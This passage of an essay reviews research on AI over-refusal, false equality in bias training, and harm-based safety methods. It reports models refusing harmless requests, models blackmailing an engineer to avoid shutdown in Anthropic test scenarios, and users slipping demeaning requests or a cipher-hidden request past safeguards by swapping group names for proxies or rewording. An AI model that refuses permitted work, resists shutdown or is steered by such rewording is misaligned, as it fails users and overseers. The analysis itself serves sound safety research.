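Newer evidence also suggests that safety and over-refusal needn't rise together. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, over-refusal ranged from 0.26 to 40.70 percent and had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (−0.032). This supports the defenders less strongly than it seems to, because the audit's two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful, and such measurement errors push a correlation towards zero.

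### False equality

A model trained to ignore groups may also deny real differences between them, an error that can be called false equality. Garg and colleagues saw an early form of this when logit pairing made their classifier miss 83 toxic comments about identity groups that the original had caught, and correctly classify only 20 that the original had got wrong. In 27 of the 83, the comment was toxic partly because of the group it named, so the same comment with a different group swapped in didn't deserve the same score.

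To pair only comments that should get equal scores, Garg and colleagues applied the penalty to harmless comments alone, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity terms nearly identical, and the classifier used those representations for every comment.

Wang and colleagues found that telling chatbots to be unbiased could turn correct answers into wrong ones. A model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on Wang and colleagues' tests, which include questions where the right answer depends on the group.

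In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the value-based half of that benchmark. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. In their remedy, the model first decides whether group membership matters to the question, then answers it. The table gives the share of questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered correctly. The figures for questions where groups should be treated alike are derived from its overall accuracy.

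| Question | Groups differ: direct answer | Groups differ: two steps | Groups alike: direct answer | Groups alike: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which assumption is more harmful? | 17% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Which phrase is more harmful? | 27% | 44% | 92% | 94% |
| Does a group need help entering an occupation? | 77% | 90% | 44% | 14% |
| Who should avoid, or be preferred for, a cultural activity? | 40% | 56% | 96% | 65% |

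The first two rows matter most for demeaning requests. When asked directly, GPT-5.6 Luna usually failed to identify remarks that, according to the benchmark, would harm one group more than another. When it considered the difference first, it missed fewer of these remarks and made few new errors. On the other two questions, the same step led it to report relevant differences where there were none. However, Zhang and colleagues allowed only single-letter answers, and models might do better if they could reason in writing.

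They also tested an instruction to avoid bias and stereotypes. GPT-5.6 Luna answered the question about occupations, then answered it again with this instruction, and its second answer scored only 4.8 percent where groups differ. Repeating the question without the instruction gave 6.4 percent, so most of the drop seems to come from asking again, which the model may treat as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

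*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct false equality through training. The model had to say whether answering a question correctly required recognising a difference between groups, and explain why. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to direct its religious education, but an employer should not consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on explanations written by a stronger model, and Llama's accuracy rose from 39.0 to 68.8 percent by the end of training.

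That gain is weak evidence about false equality, because the original Llama mostly made the opposite mistake. Its answers treated a difference as relevant for 88.6 percent of the questions, when this was true of only about half. Accuracy rose from 11.3 to 72.6 percent on questions that called for equal treatment and hardly changed on the others. A separate test with 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education gives better evidence. The share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8 to 77.5 percent, and refusals fell from 34.3 to 3.0 percent.

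The fine-tuning also made some of the model's explanations more harmful, an effect Pan and colleagues call harm drift. For example, the model might correctly allow the diocese's preference but justify it by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. This drift occurred on 435 of the 1,624 test questions. Further training on safer explanations reduced the number to 119, but it used the same test questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The final model never abstained on four outside safety tests, where the original had abstained 22.8 percent of the time. Toxicity scores fell on two of these tests, but a hate-speech classifier gave higher scores on two, which Pan and colleagues attribute mostly to the classifier's errors.

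Defenders can accept that groups sometimes differ and limit equal treatment to tasks where the difference shouldn't count. Karvonen and Marks, for example, want to neutralise race in hiring decisions without removing everything a model knows about it. For refusals, the clearest case is a request so vicious that a model should refuse it whoever the target is. A developer could apply the pairing penalty only to such requests, leaving out borderline jokes and factual questions. But when Garg and colleagues tried to limit the penalty to some comments, its effect spread to others, so the developer would have to check that the model could still tell groups apart in other requests.

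## Defences that judge the harm itself

Instead of equalising treatment across groups, a developer can have a model work out what an answer would do to people. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Any list of protected groups is finite.
2. The possible substitutes for a listed name are unlimited.
3. An insult does the same harm after the substitution.

The conclusion is that a safeguard has to assess the harm, because a check for names will always miss some substitutes.

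### How well the argument holds

A model trained with a written list of protected groups may learn to protect groups that aren't on it, so a short list doesn't prove that the model protects only those groups. The chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested often refused jokes about the poor, a group that the published hate rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't mention. In Brito and colleagues' experiment, a small Llama model trained on examples about other groups learned to resist most attacks on Native Americans.

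Users can invent any number of names for the minority in the imaginary town, and can describe the same residents in endless ways by their streets, bus routes or football ground. But an insult works only if readers recognise the target, and perhaps a dozen phrases would bring the minority to most people's minds. A developer could list those phrases, but each new city or language would need its own list, and people can coin new terms when a platform blocks the old ones. Lists could therefore cover the most common proxies, but never the names users invent.

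Whether the harm remains depends on the substitution. An insult to the district still applies to most of the minority, along with the other residents, so the total harm may increase. An insult to everyone in the town is less likely to preserve the harm, because few readers would think of the minority.

When the group is fictional, the harm depends on what happens later. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) graded chatbot answers on a scale that combines how bad the worst outcome would be with how likely it is. Moderate harm counts as low if it is unlikely to occur, and as moderate if it has a real chance of occurring. A soldier's rant about an imaginary people in the middle of a novel would probably rate low. Fifty polished paragraphs of contempt with a blank for the group's name would rate higher, since the blank suggests that somebody plans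 to fill in a real group.

Replacing a people with its government usually removes the harm. A report that a government tortures prisoners is about what officials did, and it may protect the people who live there. A safeguard designed on the assumption that the harm always remains would block such reports. The harm does remain when a writer names the state but accuses it of something that only makes sense as a stereotype of the people, such as being cunning by birth.

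Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that checking names is not enough. The conclusion also requires models to judge harm reliably, and only experiments can establish whether they do. A model that judges harm would still have to take groups into account, since the damage an insult does depends partly on its target.

### What developers have tried

Several recent methods rely less on matching requests and more on judging answers or on the model understanding the reasons for a restriction. The table describes each method and shows how far its developers tested it beyond the training examples.

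| Method | What developers train or check | What they tested | Did a test swap groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment (OpenAI, 2024) | Reasoning about written safety policies, and the answer | Jailbreaks, harmless questions that look harmful, unfamiliar safety scenarios | No |
| Safe completions (OpenAI, 2025) | The safety and usefulness of the answer | About 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users | No |
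| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Labels for a text under a policy supplied at run time | Several policies at once, and two moderation datasets | No |
| Teaching reasons (Anthropic, 2026) | The reasons for an action as well as the action | Opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes | No |
| Reorganised Model Spec (OpenAI, 2026) | A published set of values for future training | Training results still to come | No |

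None of these tests compared a demeaning request about a listed group with the same request about a substitute, so any benefit against proxy substitution is inferred from how the models handled other unfamiliar requests.

### Teaching the policy to the model

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) addresses a problem much like the one with the thirty names. In ordinary safety training, developers use their policy to label examples, and the model has to guess the policy from the labels. In deliberative alignment, they teach the model the policy's text:

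1. They train a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using no safety data.
2. They add the relevant safety policy to each training prompt and have a model write out its reasoning about the policy, followed by an answer.
3. They delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. They use reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the policies scores the answers.

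OpenAI used this method on o1 and compared the model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 was better than the others at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions. OpenAI also reports that the method generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. In OpenAI's main example, a user asks for help evading the police and hides the request in a simple letter cipher. The model decodes the request, matches it to the policy and refuses.

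A request about the district isn't disguised, so the model would have to supply a fact about who lives there. Reasoning in writing gives it a chance to do this, but the example doesn't show that it would.

Deliberative alignment makes a model follow its policy more closely, so it is a harm-based defence only if the policy itself describes harm. If the hate policy is a closed list, a model that has learned it perfectly could reason that the district isn't on the list and write the essay, while a model with a vaguer grasp of the policy might refuse.

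*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* tested a related method, in which a model learns to reason about each request using guidelines that cover several perspectives on safety. This significantly improved the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cautions that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It describes deliberative alignment as a partial solution to this problem.

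### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the newer o3 model still relied too much on the wording of a request. It gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic device when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same details more bluntly. Proxy substitution exploits a similar weakness by changing the wording while keeping the content much the same.

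Their remedy, safe completion, rewards a model for the answer it gives rather than for correctly choosing between refusing and complying. For each answer i, the reward is

rᵢ = hᵢ × sᵢ

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Offering useful alternatives counts as helpful, so a model can get a good reward without doing what the user asked.

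The safety score measures compliance with a written policy for the relevant kind of harm. The made-up scores in the table show why this matters when someone asks for an insulting essay about the imaginary district.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Reward if the policy describes harm | Reward if the policy lists groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insulting essay | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
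| An essay criticising how the council runs the district | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

The same training favours the essay about the council if the policy describes harm, but favours the insult if the policy only lists groups.

Yuan and colleagues describe rewriting OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour to focus on harm. The old policy required the model to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the model decides based on whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. This test works better for weapons than for insults, because almost anyone can write an insult without help. A comparable rule for demeaning text would need to account for the text's effect on readers and targets, and perhaps also its volume and polish.

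To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. The prompts came from ChatGPT users, and 13.65 percent of them, roughly 1,200, concerned hate or harassment. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 10 percentage points on malicious prompts and by 9 points on prompts with unclear intent. In the controlled comparison, safe completion also made answers to malicious hate prompts safer, the most relevant result for demeaning text. But the prompts weren't matched by group, so the improvement could have come entirely from requests that named listed groups.

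The unsafe answers that remained were less severe. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In the controlled comparison, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the other model's, and they judged the safe-completion model more helpful much more often. They reviewed only prompts about illicit behaviour, so the hate results have no comparable human check.

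Some work on constructive answers, such as *ALTSTEER (2026)*, preserves a model's existing decisions about when to refuse and adds explanations and alternatives to its refusals. A model that answered the request about the district before would presumably still answer it.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional guard classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy may mean collecting new examples. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) presents two open models that instead read a policy supplied with each text, reason about it and produce a label. A company could give them a rule that prohibits contempt for people because of where they come from and doesn't name any place.

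The larger model labelled every policy it received correctly in 46.3 percent of OpenAI's internal tests. GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, and the version of the larger model without the safeguard training scored 32.5 percent. These figures understate accuracy on individual policies, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. For example, a classifier with an independent 77 percent chance of labelling each policy correctly would get three out of three right only 46 percent of the time. On two public moderation datasets, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent.

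OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model that reads a written policy. A company that knows exactly which insults it wants to catch may therefore prefer a conventional classifier. A model that reads a policy should have more of an advantage with a new proxy, for which nobody has labelled examples, but OpenAI's tests don't isolate such cases.

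A model that labels harmful content well also doesn't necessarily respond safely itself. When OpenAI tested the larger safeguard model as a chatbot, a use it advises against, 82.8 percent of its responses in a difficult test of threatening hate were safe, compared with 89.8 percent for the original model. A company would need to keep the judge separate from the model that writes the answers, or train the writing model as well.

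### Teaching reasons and values

Anthropic has made a similar change in how it trains Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the company is moving from simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. An explanation of why prejudice is wrong could also apply to prejudices that the principle doesn't name, including contempt for a district.

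Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Anthropic mostly chooses judgement, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to find the best action in cases the rules would not cover. The constitution plays a large part in training, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

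Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* provides experimental support for teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. The researchers gave models fictional scenarios in which they could misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of a model behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the model also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent.

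The researchers then tried examples much less similar to the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

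These results count against the idea that a model can only learn to avoid the particular situations in its training data. By analogy, a model that had learned why demeaning people is wrong might also refuse to insult "the district". But it could accept that reason and still miss that "the district" means the minority, because seeing this requires knowing who lives there. Recognising blackmail doesn't require that kind of knowledge. The rewritten examples may also have been better in other ways, and Anthropic found that the quality and variety of training data made a considerable difference.

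OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec has a similar aim. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. One of the revision's five core values is minimising harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means keeping within fixed safety limits and considering an action's likely effects. If readers will predictably understand an essay about the district as an attack on its minority, the model should take that into account.

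However, OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of its five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The result for the district therefore depends on whether the model treats the essay as hate, which a user can't authorise, or as ordinary rudeness, which a user can.

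Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is still a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Proxy substitution is a difficult case because the harm depends on what a word means to a particular audience.

### A harm test applied

A reviewer or model could assess demeaning text with four questions:

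1. Whom does the text describe, including anyone readers will recognise behind the words?
2. Does it assign a trait to people because of their birth or origin?
3. How easily could someone redirect it at another group?
4. What legitimate uses does it have?

Suppose a user asks for a short article about why people from a certain valley are always late, and the valley has no connection with any minority. The model should write it. The article assigns a trait to everyone from the valley, but the trait is mild. Someone could easily redirect the article at another group unless the jokes depend on local details, such as a road that floods. The article could serve as a newspaper column or a wedding speech.

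Now suppose most people in the valley belong to a minority whom employers refuse to hire because they consider them unreliable. The request is unchanged, but the article would support a stereotype that keeps people out of work. The model could still write about the flooded road and the infrequent buses, which would keep much of the humour without blaming the residents' character.

The same questions apply to other kinds of text.

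| Question | Regional joke | Criticism of a state | Fantasy novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it describe? | People from the region, and perhaps a minority associated with it | Officials and their policies | An invented people, perhaps modelled on a real one |
| Does it assign a trait by birth or origin? | Usually, but often a mild one | Not if it concerns what officials did | Often, in a character's speech |
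| Is it easy to redirect? | Very | Seldom, because it depends on particular events | Sometimes, if a speech makes sense without the plot |
| What are its legitimate uses? | Comedy and banter | Journalism, protest and scholarship | Storytelling, including stories against persecution |
| Usual result | Write it | Write it | Write it |

The joke is the easiest of these texts to redirect, and comedians tell many of the same regional jokes about different regions. But it may also be the least harmful. Redirection should therefore count against a text only if the content would be seriously harmful when aimed at someone else. Under this rule, it would count against a joke that portrays a region's people as vermin, but not against one about slow drivers.

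Criticising a state's actions is different from criticising its people's ancestry, but one essay can do both. It might begin with a ministry that jails journalists and end by claiming that the country's people are born to obey. A model can write the criticism of the ministry without softening it and leave out the claim about the people. This is better than refusing the whole essay, and the reward for safe completions would favour it.

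For the novel, the fourth question usually decides the result. The result might change if the user dropped the story and asked for twenty leaflet versions of the soldier's speech, or if the whole book were a thin allegory against a real minority. A model that has seen only one scene can't tell whether the book is such an allegory, so it should probably give the novelist the benefit of the doubt.

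### Objections to judging harm

Judgements of harm can be inconsistent. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, one automated judge labelled ten times as many of a model's answers harmful as another did. Defenders of this approach can reply that category lists also leave hard cases open, such as whatever OpenAI's "etc." covers. A developer could run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, a majority of three would be right 89.6 percent of the time. But a model is likely to repeat its mistakes on the same text, so the actual gain would be smaller.

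A second kind of inconsistency affects users, who may not know in advance what a model will refuse. OpenAI argues that specific policies reduce variation between similar requests and make behaviour easier to understand. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation, however intelligent it is. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what that meant, and the public would have no stated boundary to debate.

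Developers can meet much of this objection by using a list to set a minimum level of protection that nobody has to argue about, and a harm test to cover people outside the list. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution that needs case law to settle unforeseen cases, and it already publishes worked examples. These would help with proxies only if they included difficult cases, and Mowshowitz finds the new Spec weak on those.

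Reasoning about every text also takes a lot of computation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has used up to 16 percent of its total computing power for safety reasoning in recent launches. OpenAI limits this load by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its reasoning model assesses. It also sometimes lets that model finish its check after the user has begun to receive an answer.

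This saving could reintroduce the original problem if the fast classifier looks for group names, because a passage about the district would never reach the model that could detect the harm. A developer could instead choose a fast classifier that detects contemptuous language regardless of its target, and send a random sample of the texts it doesn't flag for full assessment. The sample would show what the fast classifier misses, but most of the harmful texts it misses would still get through.

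The most serious objection is that the judge may have hidden biases. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, working from a written policy, wrongly flagged harmless posts about Africans far more often than harmless posts about women. In Le Jeune and colleagues' study, models underrated the harm of stereotypes about immigration status, income and education. A judge with that bias would in effect apply an unwritten list of protected groups, and would give weak protection to the people a harm test is supposed to add to the written one.

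Reading the judge's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect uneven labelling of insults. OpenAI warns that its safeguard models' written reasoning can contain invented content and language that doesn't reflect the policy they are applying. The larger safeguard model scored 0.93 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the established bias test, up from its predecessor's 0.87. But BBQ measures answers to questions about people, and a model could do well on it while still labelling insults unevenly.

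Defenders can reply that a list is biased too, since somebody chose whom to leave out. Anyone who reads the policy can see that bias, but finding a judge's bias takes testing. A developer can give the judge three versions of an insulting passage that differ only in whether the target is the minority, its district or a wealthy suburb, and compare the harm ratings. A lower rating for the suburb might be justified, but a much lower rating for the district than for the minority would suggest that the judge is still relying on the name.
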